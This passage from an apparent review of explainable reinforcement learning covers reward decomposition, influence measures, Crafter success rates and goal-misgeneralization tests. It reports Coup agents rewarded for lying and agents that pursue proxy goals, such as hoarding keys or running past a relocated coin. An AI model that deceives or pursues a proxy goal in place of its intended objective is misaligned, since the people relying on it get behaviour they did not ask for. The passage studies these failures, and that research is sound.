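The agent mines because mining has a total value of 6 and drinking has a total of 5. Removing the ore part reverses the choice, but removing the safety part doesn't, so the agent mined for the ore even though drinking was safer. Subtracting the drinking row from the mining row gives the same answer. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this difference as $\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$, which here is +4 for ore and −3 for safety.

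Comparing the two actions is essential because the largest part of an estimate may have nothing to do with the choice, although *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that it is enough to look at the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise. If the critic had a third part for staying alive, worth 20 with either action, it would be the largest part of both totals, but removing it would still leave mining ahead by 1.

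The result also depends on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the reward for ore is split into five parts, one for each kind, and each part is worth 1 for mining and 0.2 for drinking. Removing any one of them leaves mining ahead by 5 to 4.8, so no single ore appears to matter, although the agent and its choice are the same as before. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model makes this division instead of the designer, by reading the code of the reward function and splitting it into named components.

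Removing a part can also be a practical way to control an agent. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. The agents received a reward of 10 for winning and 1 each for lying successfully, catching an opponent's lie and provoking a mistaken challenge. After training, the researchers set the weight of the lying part to zero or below, and report that the agents lied less without becoming much worse at winning.

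A weight of zero removes only the direct reward for lying. If a lie also improves the agent's chances of winning, the part of the value estimate that comes from winning still favours it, so an agent that keeps lying could be doing so to win. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the parts hold only for the policy the agent has already learned, so the test also doesn't show how an agent would behave if it had never been rewarded for lying.

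### The influence measure

Comparing actions one by one is impractical when they are continuous, such as the power of an engine. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced a measure of *influence*, which estimates how far the agent's action would shift if one component disappeared. Ideally, they would train a new agent without the component. To save computing time, they compare a single small improvement to the action with and without it:

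$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy selects, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_a$ is taken with respect to the action, not the policy's parameters, and its length is the steepness of the estimate. A component's *fractional influence* is its influence divided by the sum of all components' influences.

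The two totals differ only by component $i$, so the measure reduces to the steepness of that component's estimate, multiplied by its weight and $\lambda$. A component whose estimate is the same for every action has zero influence, even if that estimate is large. If a little more engine power raises the landing estimate at a rate of 3 and lowers the fuel estimate at a rate of 1, their fractional influences are 75% and 25%.

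If a well-trained agent settles on the power that maximizes the total, the two slopes must cancel, for example at +2 and −2. Each component then has an influence of 50%, even if one brings much more reward. Influence is therefore better read as how strongly a component pushes the current action up or down than as its share of the expected reward.

### Which rewards mattered early and late

MacGlashan and colleagues plotted influence over the course of training in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with nine reward components. Each component appears as a coloured band, whose thickness at any point in training shows the component's average fractional influence over ten runs. The bands fill the height of the plot, with the component that has the most influence at the end of training at the bottom. A band can move up or down because the bands below it change, so only its thickness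 shows its influence.

The penalty for crashing had a large influence at first, but its influence then declined. The reward for landing had almost no influence at the start of training. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. The components for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. Designers add such *shaping rewards* to guide an agent towards the real objective, and the researchers suspect that this agent relied on them too much. Several other components never had much influence.

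They tested a similar interpretation on a two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. Later, the reward had more influence. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they trained new agents with a penalty weight that started at 0.01 and gradually rose to 1. These agents made more forward progress early in training than agents with a constant weight. This is much better evidence than the plot alone, because changing the penalty's weight had the effect they expected from the plot.

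The order can also change within an episode. In one run by a trained robot, the forward reward had more influence except at two points, when the robot nearly fell into a pit and when it got stuck at an obstacle.

### How splitting the estimate can change the agent

Learning many value estimates is harder than learning one. Across eight simulated tasks, the simplest version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method did clearly worse than the same algorithm with an undivided critic. They had to modify their method to match that algorithm's performance.

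In *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026) tested this more directly with agents that traded in a simulated market. Two agents had the same total reward and the same four-output critic design. One critic learned from the error in the total, and the other from the error in each component. If one estimate is 3 too high and another is 3 too low, the errors cancel in the total, so the first critic learns nothing, while the second corrects both estimates.

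More accurate component estimates didn't make the agent trade better. The agent trained on separate components had lower risk-adjusted returns over 30 paired runs in which market risk changed. Its largest fall from a peak in account value was also about 1.5 percentage points greater. The networks were very small, and the result may not carry over to games like Crafter. But it shows that splitting the value estimate can change the agent people wanted to understand.

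### Influence predictors in Crafter

This problem doesn't arise if researchers leave the critic alone and train separate networks beside the agent. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call these networks *influence predictors*. Each one learns from the agent's experience but receives only one class of reward, $c$:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

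Because of the absolute value, a predictor for a penalty has high values near the source of danger. The maximum means that these values are calculated as if the agent will head for that source, so a predictor for falling down stairs would be high beside the stairs even if the agent always walked past them. The predictors don't affect the agent's actions.

For Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained an agent called the Digger to find a diamond on a fixed map. It earned a reward of 50 for the diamond and smaller rewards for other digging achievements, and lost reward for making swords or killing creatures. Fifteen predictors covered ten digging achievements, four discouraged achievements and health. Here the researchers used an on-policy version of the training method, which learns from what the agent actually goes on to do.

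Alabdulkarim and colleagues standardised each predictor's values and plotted them over an episode. The curve for an achievement rises until the agent unlocks it and then drops at once, leaving a spike. They say the curves reveal the agent's "goal hierarchy".

The curves support a weaker claim, that their spikes show when the agent unlocks each achievement. Discounting makes an accurate estimate rise as the agent gets closer to a reward, and the estimate falls afterwards because each achievement gives a reward only once per episode. Crafter's technology tree fixes much of the order in which the agent unlocks achievements.

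Standardising also makes it impossible to rank the rewards by the heights of their curves, because each curve shows only how a predictor's value compares with its usual level. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a diamond 60 steps away is worth about 2.3, more than twice as much as any other reward that is about to arrive. The other reward could still have the higher curve on the standardised plot.

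To check faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the predictors' outputs, subtracting those for penalties, and compared the result with the agent's own value estimate. The average error was 3.13% over nine runs, all with the same agent and map. This close match in the total doesn't establish that the individual predictions are right. An overestimate for wood could cancel an underestimate for stone, and the diamond probably accounts for most of the total.

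In a simpler grid world, Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared actions instead. The combined predictors picked the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one predictor was fairly strong. They attribute errors in other states to a lack of experience, since the agent rarely visits states that matter little for reaching its goal. The discount factors may also have contributed. The predictors used 0.5 and the agent used 0.99, so a reward five steps away was weighted by 0.03 for the predictors and 0.95 for the agent.

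Members of the same group later took a different approach. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how the world would have to differ for the agent to prefer another action. The explanation describes that difference instead of comparing reward components.

### Timing and errors

Estimates split by source don't show when each reward will arrive. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train the estimator to predict each of the next several rewards separately. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas by predicting the probability of each kind of event at each future step.

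Their example is a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger without running out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger after four or five steps. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger after 18 or more steps. A single bar for the pickup reward would be somewhat shorter in the second case, but it wouldn't show that the taxi's plan had changed.

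Ruggeri and colleagues could also calculate the true probabilities, because their taxi world is small. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, since the average squared errors were below 0.001 for every kind of event. But the largest errors averaged up to 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and up to 0.78 for those it didn't. The errors for rejected actions matter because explaining a choice usually means comparing it with a rejected action, which the agent may have tried much less often.

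Splitting an estimate can at least expose some errors. In Lunar Lander, the crash component can never be positive, yet MacGlashan and colleagues found that its estimates sometimes rose above zero after the agent had learned to land. This error would not have been visible in a single estimate of total value.

### Large rewards, easy rewards and small penalties

Even an accurate part can be large for different reasons. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pacman, a normal pill pays 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. Judging by the payments alone, an observer would have ranked pills last. Judging by the size of the estimates, the observer would rank them first, but might wrongly conclude that the agent would choose a pill over a ghost if both were equally close. (Their studies of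 whether people can read such estimates belong to a later section.)

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) separates amount from weight by multiplying the expected future amount of each reward feature by its own weight. In Pacman, an agent might expect to eat 30 normal pills worth 1 point each and two power pills worth 5 each, so the normal pills contribute 30 points because there are many of them. The expected amounts still depend on behaviour, and in the football study they describe how players acted in the recorded matches.

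A small reward can also determine what an agent does once the larger ones have run out. Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with an undivided critic in Craftax-Classic and found that its value estimate fell towards zero as it collected achievements. In 69% of 10,000 test episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. The estimate was negative just before 72% of these deaths. Losing health is the only source of negative reward in the game, so the negative estimates must reflect expected health losses. Each lost point of health reduces the reward by only 0.1, a tenth of what an achievement adds, but dying in lava carries no penalty. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

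The game's rules were enough to identify the component responsible in this case, but usually they aren't. Naderi and colleagues also found that giving the agent a wood pickaxe when stone was nearby typically lowered the estimate, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. They explain that the critic associates a fuller inventory with less remaining reward. The reward for making a pickaxe would no longer be available, while the reward for stone would be within reach, and a single total can't show how much each contributed. They suggest replacing the total with a structured set of values.

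## Success rates and records of behaviour

Reading an agent's value estimates requires access to its critic, and often control over its training. An outsider may have only a record of behaviour: what the agent observed, what it did, and which achievements it unlocked in each episode. The record shows how often the agent does something, but it is harder to infer what the agent can do or is trying to do.

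### Crafter's success rates and score

Hafner defines an achievement's success rate as the fraction of episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. In his benchmark, an agent trains for one million steps, and the rate covers every episode of that training. An agent that never collects stone in the first half of its episodes and always does in the second half therefore gets a rate of 50%.

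The Crafter score combines the 22 rates into one number:

$$S = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate for achievement $i$ in percent, and $N$ is 22. The score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. Hafner chose it because it rewards breadth. He considers a rise from 0% to 1% on diamonds a meaningful improvement, but not a rise from 90% to 95% on wood.

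The three-task agent from earlier sections collects wood in 98% of attempts, makes a stone pickaxe in 40% and never gets a diamond. Its score on these three tasks is $(99 \times 41 \times 1)^{1/3} - 1$, or about 15. An agent that succeeded at each task 15% of the time would also score 15. If the first agent began to find a diamond in 1% of attempts, its score would rise to 19.1, while collecting wood in every attempt would raise it only to 15.1.

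Real agents with similar scores can also behave differently. Hafner's agents trained with PPO and Rainbow, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, scored 4.6% and 4.3% respectively. Rainbow's agents defeated a zombie in 39.6% of episodes, compared with 2.0% for PPO's, while PPO's agents made a wood pickaxe in 21.1%, compared with 4.8% for Rainbow's. But Rainbow's average reward near the end of training was slightly higher than PPO's, at 5.0 to 4.2, although both figures varied a lot.

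Success rates also reflect both ability and choice. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five practised human players, who made a wood pickaxe in all 100 and a wood sword in only 45. Both tools require wood and a nearby table, so the players presumably could have made the sword more often and chose not to.

### Which skills current agents learn

Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent in Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, 100,000 times Hafner's budget. The table shows some of its success rates, in percent, at different points in training:

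| Achievement | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 91.9 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Collect a sapling | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Drink water | 25.1 | 60.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0 | 20.9 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
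| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a grown plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

By the end of training, the agent unlocked 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90% of episodes. The exceptions were diamonds and grown plants, which were also the hardest for Hafner's human players, with success rates of 12% and 8%. The agent's final rates give a score of about 92 under Hafner's formula, compared with 50.5 for the humans. Scores are hard to interpret without knowing the amount of training. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 24.8 for PPO in the same game after five million steps.

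Even the low success rates may partly reflect what this agent chose to do, because it often walked into lava, and the agent trained with a death penalty did better on both diamonds and plants.

Agents have learned much less of the full version of Craftax. *Multi-Agent Craftax* reported in 2025 that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. Mitsides and colleagues reported a reward of 48.55 in 2026, which is about 21% of the maximum. As far as the *CODE-SHARP* researchers knew, trained agents had reached only the first four of the nine levels, so skills that depend on the deeper levels remain unlearned. After only a million steps of training, the agent in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) got 7.09% of the maximum reward and a score of 2.40%.

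### Why acquisition order is weak evidence

With a reliability threshold of 50%, Naderi and colleagues' agent learned to drink before it learned to make a stone pickaxe, but the order was reversed with a threshold of 90%.

The technology tree also fixes part of the order. For example, an agent's success rate for tables can never exceed its rate for wood. Crafter's requirements fix the order for 60 of the 231 pairs of achievements, and for 39 of the 45 pairs among the diamond and its nine prerequisites.

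Some achievements also come early because they happen by accident. Hafner's random agent woke up in 93.6% of episodes, collected a sapling in 50.2% and collected wood in 24.4%. Naderi and colleagues' agent woke up in 90.9% of episodes after only about 100,000 steps. Waking up was its first skill by either threshold, but it did so no more often than the random agent.

Finally, a list of when skills first appear leaves out later losses. The success rate for saplings fell from 97.4% to 88.4% between 100 million and one billion steps, then recovered. The agent may have partly lost the skill, or it may have had less use for saplings until it learned to eat the grown plants, and the rates fit both explanations. In a clearer case, described in an earlier section, a Minecraft agent repeatedly lost and regained its underground skills.

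However, a drop in success rate does not always mean the agent has lost a skill. The final percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from 36 episodes, and the percentages at 10 billion steps are consistent with 59. The decline in iron pickaxes from 96.6% to 94.4% would then be two failures in 59 episodes followed by two in 36. By the same reasoning, the drop in saplings is 4 failures in 153 episodes followed by 14 in 121, which is harder to attribute to chance.

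### A comparison that separates the causes

To find out how much of an acquisition order is due to the agent, researchers could train many agents in the same technology tree:

1. They would use one learning method with several reward schemes, including one with no reward from the game, and repeat each several times.
2. They would run a random agent in the same worlds and count a skill as acquired only once its rate was clearly above the random agent's.
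3. They would test saved copies throughout training and record losses as well as first appearances.
4. They would repeat the experiment with changed recipes.

If two skills appeared in the same order under every reward scheme, the cause would probably be the tree or the difficulty of the skills. If the order changed with the reward, the change would be evidence of what the reward had taught the agent. If the order changed between runs of the same set-up, the change would be mostly chance. The changed recipes would show which parts of the order depended on the game's rules.

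Hafner's results allow a rough version of this comparison. One of his agents, RND, got no reward from the game and instead sought out unfamiliar observations. The figures are percentage success rates over all of training, so they depend on both how early an agent learned to do something and how often it did so afterwards.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Rainbow | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
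| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 97.4 | 66.7 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 74.9 | 83.0 |
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 24.0 | 30.3 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 21.1 |
| Defeat a zombie | 0.1 | 0.3 | 39.6 | 2.0 |

Wood, table and pickaxe come in the same order in every column, as the rules require. Waking up ranks first or second for three agents and fifth for RND, so the tree doesn't determine its rank. Rainbow's agents defeated zombies more often than they made pickaxes, while PPO's agents made pickaxes more often. Since both had the same reward, the difference must come from the learning methods or their settings.

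An agent can also unlock achievements without being rewarded for them. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) trained in Craftax-Classic with no task reward and unlocked more achievements than RND. A record of an agent collecting wood therefore does not show that it was rewarded for doing so.

Naderi and colleagues' comparison of agents trained with and without a penalty for dying is closer to a controlled test, because the learning method and random seed stayed the same. But they trained only one agent of each kind, and the two also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. They report that the rate declined over 10 billion steps for the agent with the penalty and over 100 billion for the other. This difference could account for some of the improvement on diamonds and plants.

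Qi and colleagues changed the agent's guidance without changing its rewards. In their method, a language model writes a program that suggests goals to the agent and gives each a priority weight. After 10 million steps, agents with the full method scored 43.9 and had unlocked the diamond. Agents without the weights scored 35.3, and their deepest achievement was one level short of the diamond. The weights helped agents reach late achievements sooner, but such a difference may not last. Pappalardo and colleagues trained agents under two different orderings and found a 94% overlap between the goals achieved by the end of training.

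### Doing something on request

In ordinary Crafter, the agent gets credit for any achievement and can't be asked for a particular one. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) introduces a version with instructions, each a sequence of up to five goals such as "make stone pickaxe". The agent gets a reward of 1 for each goal it completes. The goals include most of the original achievements, as well as travelling to particular coordinates. Grigsby and colleagues added the travel goals partly because an agent with only 22 skills might ignore the instruction and run through everything it knew.

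Most instructions fail early in training, so the system also uses *relabelling*. After an episode, it rewrites the instruction to include things the agent happened to achieve, and then trains the agent as though these had been its goals all along. The table compares success rates in percent for an agent with Crafter's usual reward and two agents that received single-goal instructions in the test:

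| Achievement | Usual reward | Instructed | Instructed, no relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 95.8 | 99.9 | 4.5 |
| Drink water | 93.3 | 99.9 | 79.2 |
| Eat a cow | 81.1 | 96.6 | 15.2 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 86.3 | 97.8 | 0 |
| Collect coal | 69.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Collect iron | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with relabelling did better on request than the other agent did unprompted, probably because an agent with the usual reward has to fit many achievements into one life. Such an agent's success rate can therefore underestimate what it could do with only one task.

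The result for waking up shows the opposite problem. Grigsby and colleagues left "wake up" out of the training instructions, but the agent with relabelling learned the phrase from episodes in which it woke up by accident. The agent without relabelling never encountered the phrase, and its 4.5% success rate came from waking up by chance. Random agents in ordinary Crafter wake up in over 90% of episodes, so a high rate there is very weak evidence that an agent can wake up when asked.

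A success rate of zero on an instruction can also be misleading. One version of the agent, which had practised extra goals such as standing near iron, never succeeded when told only to collect iron. When told to make a stone pickaxe and then collect iron, it found iron nearly 40% of the time. It could evidently carry out both steps, but the shorter instruction didn't lead it to do so.

An agent that collects wood in 99.9% of attempts when told to might collect it almost as often when told to drink, since it needs wood for so much else. The difference between the two rates would be a better measure of how far it follows the instruction than the first rate alone. Grigsby and colleagues do report that the agent didn't waste time on unrelated goals, even when it failed at long journeys.

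*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 512 goals in the full game of Craftax and 136 in Craftax-Classic. In most episodes, the agent didn't reach its assigned goal, but it often achieved others along the way. The researchers therefore trained two networks on the same experience. One learns about every goal from every step. The other takes the assigned goal as an input and learns only about that goal. The agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' value estimates.

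Accidental success can turn into success on request, as it did with coal. When the second network trained alone, it never learned to collect coal on request. In the combined system, the first network learned from coal that the agent had collected while pursuing other goals. It then sometimes succeeded on request, which gave the second network examples to learn from. The second network became much better at collecting coal than the first. Early in such a run, a log of collected items would contain coal even though the agent couldn't reliably collect it on request.

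### Recovering skills and their nesting from a record

Success rates require a list of achievements. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method, HiSD, that looks for skills in recordings of what an agent saw. HiSD uses no actions, rewards or labels, but someone must specify the maximum number of skills, $K$.

The first stage assigns each frame of the recording to one of $K$ skills. Let $\Gamma$ be a table of these assignments, with a row for each frame and a column for each skill. HiSD chooses the table that minimises

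$$\langle C,\Gamma\rangle + \alpha R(\Gamma) + \lambda D(\Gamma)$$

The first term measures how much each frame differs visually from a typical frame of its assigned skill. The second penalises assigning nearby frames to different skills, which stops the labels from switching rapidly. The third penalises an overall mix of skills that is far from an expected one, usually an even split. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ weight the last two terms.

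The second stage reduces each run of identical labels to one symbol and looks for repeated sequences. Suppose one episode becomes "wood, table, pickaxe, stone" and another "wood, table, sword". The pair "wood, table" occurs in both, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, A. The episodes are now "A, pickaxe, stone" and "A, sword". The method repeats this step until no adjacent pair occurs twice, and new symbols may contain earlier ones. The result is a tree for each episode, with the basic skills at the bottom.

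Harvey and colleagues checked the discovered segments against labels derived from the game, such as changes in the inventory. Their main measure is the number of frames that a discovered segment and a true one share, divided by the number of frames that at least one of them covers. If one covers frames 1 to 10 and the other frames 6 to 15, the overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33%. The table shows average overlap when each discovered skill had to keep the same meaning across all episodes. CompILE and OMPN, the two earlier methods, also received the agent's actions and the correct order of subtasks.

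| Recordings | HiSD | CompILE | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: collect wood and stone twice each, any order | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| Craftax: make a stone pickaxe, fixed order | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Minecraft: 14 broad skills | 33% | 5% | 8% |
| Minecraft: 44 detailed skills | 12% | 2% | 7% |

HiSD did better than the other two on everything except the simplest task, but its trees varied more than the behaviour did. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, the true labels gave the same tree for all 500 episodes, while HiSD gave 36 different ones. In Minecraft, HiSD gave a different tree for every episode, while the true labels for the 14 broad skills gave 151 different trees. Harvey and colleagues explain that the second stage can't tolerate noise, so a single wrong segment creates a new sequence.

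The recovered skills are useful, at least in simple tasks. The researchers trained policies to imitate the skills, this time using the actions as well. A new agent that could use these policies and their nesting learned to make a wood pickaxe, while an agent limited to basic actions did not.

A tree recovered in this way describes the behaviour and not necessarily the agent. The Craftax recordings came from a planning program that used hand-written rules about the game, not from a reinforcement learning agent. HiSD would find the same nesting in identical recordings from a single undivided network. The "true" trees aren't independent evidence of nesting either, because Harvey and colleagues generated them by running the second stage of their own method on the correct labels.

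### Competence profiles

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, add information about the agent's state at each moment. Their tool needs more than a record of behaviour, because it also reads the outputs of the agent's networks, such as action probabilities and value estimates. It doesn't need to look inside the networks. At each step, it rates the agent on up to seven dimensions, generally on a scale from −1 to 1:

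- *value*: how good the agent's critic estimates the situation to be;
- *confidence*: how strongly the policy favours particular actions;
- *goal conduciveness*: how fast the value estimate is rising or falling;
- *incongruity*: how far the latest reward and value estimate differ from what the critic had predicted;
- *riskiness*: how much is at stake in choosing the right action;
- *stochasticity*: how unpredictable the results of an action are;
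- *familiarity*: how closely several learned models of the environment agree about what will happen next.

Confidence, for example, is $1-2J$, where $J$ is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its maximum. An agent that picks evenly among four actions gets −1, and one that always picks the same action gets 1. An agent that picks one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% gets −0.36, which is lower than many people would expect. An agent can be confident and wrong, since the measure doesn't take results into account.

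Averaging each dimension over many episodes gives the agent's profile, but grouping episodes with similar profiles is more informative. Sequeira and Gervasio did this for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. They made 1,000 recordings, each covering one of the agent's lives, and grouped them by profile without using the scores. The average score across all recordings was 110. One group of 451 recordings averaged 12 points and another of 226 averaged 318, so the overall average was typical of neither, although both groups came from a similarly early stage of the game.

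The groups are less informative than they appear. All 70 recordings in one group had the same score and length, and so did all 63 in another. Each of these two groups probably repeats a single sequence of play, so the agent may have fewer distinct ways of playing than the 1,000 recordings suggest. Sequeira and Gervasio also chose five groups because five were easier to present, although their statistical criterion favoured 14.

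Comparing profiles between agents also requires care, because the tool rescales each agent's value estimates separately, so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. An agent with a high average value therefore spends most of its time near the top of its own range, but it may still collect less reward than an agent with a lower average.

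## Tests in which two goals compete

Researchers can test which of two goals an agent prefers by putting both in the same environment and observing which one it pursues. Ordinary behaviour shows which goals an agent reaches but rarely which one it would choose, because most episodes don't force a choice. Forcing one is the most direct way to measure a preference ranking, and the results often differ from what the training reward would suggest.

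### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking over it. If it reached a chest while carrying a key, the chest opened and the key was used up. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for collecting keys.

During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had the same rules and reward but twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the image, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those while there were still chests to open.

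Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. They did not measure how often this behaviour occurred.

### Why training leaves the ranking open

In the training mazes, an agent that collected keys for their own sake would have behaved much like one that collected them to open chests, and would have earned similar rewards. Training favours one policy over another only if their rewards differ, so it could select only weakly between these two.

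*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a training level can distinguish the intended goal from a *proxy goal*, which leads to similar behaviour in most of training but not everywhere. A level fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It can distinguish them if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls well short on the intended one.

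Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that only 1% of the training levels can distinguish the two goals. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best return, it may produce this one. An agent could therefore learn the wrong goal, but whether it does depends on which goal is easier for its network to learn.

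*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a more general lemma. If training does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

In Crafter, an agent needs wood for tables and tools, so early in an episode it would be hard to tell whether it collects wood for its own sake or to make things. Researchers could give it every tool and plenty of wood, then see whether it keeps chopping down trees.

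### Retraining the key collectors

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of keys and chests on a 13-by-13 grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. In the levels with 10 keys, collecting too many keys delays opening the chests and lowers the return.

With standard training, which draws levels at random in fixed proportions, the agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels had many keys. To check that this wasn't a lack of ability, the researchers also tested the agents in levels with many chests. The agents did well, except for those that had never trained on such levels. In levels with only three chests, the researchers counted the keys that agents carried, since an agent could use at most three. The count isn't perfect evidence of a preference, because picking up an extra key on the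 way to a chest may have no downside.

They also tried ranking levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in levels with many keys, so this ranking should give it more practice on those levels. One of their methods, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes edited copies of them. The researchers calculated regret exactly by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. With these exact values, ACCEL largely prevented the problem even when only one level in 100,000 had many keys.

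When the researchers instead estimated regret from the best return so far on each level, ACCEL did worse than standard training. Agents seldom got a high return by luck in levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the return possible there and treated the levels the agents most needed as nearly solved. In these experiments, training priorities influenced which goal the agents pursued as well as how fast they learned.

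### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the rate calculated for an invisible coin, so it didn't ignore the coin completely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level.

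Running to the end of the level is compatible with at least two goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which favours "move right". But the agent's critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The reward, critic and policy therefore indicate three different goals for this agent: getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right, respectively.

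### Scores from pairwise choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested far more pairs of goals. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 possible goals, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, using a different red or black object for each copy. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

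Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

A table of 276 choice rates per agent would be hard to read, so they summarised the rates with one score per object. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of two objects, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

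$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C. The agent should then choose A over B, and B over C, 73% of the time. The gap between A and C is 2 points, so it should choose A over C 88% of the time. If it chose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores could match all three rates.

Brown and Young calculated the scores with the Elo formula, developed for rating chess players, but on a different scale (1 point here is about 174 Elo points). They treated reaching neither object as another competitor and set its score to zero. If an object has a negative score, the agent is more likely to reach neither object than to reach that one.

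To test whether the scores were a good summary, the researchers fitted them to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. In 89.7% of these held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, where guessing would get about half right. This figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a distractor, an extra object that earned no reward. It excludes near-ties, in which the two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

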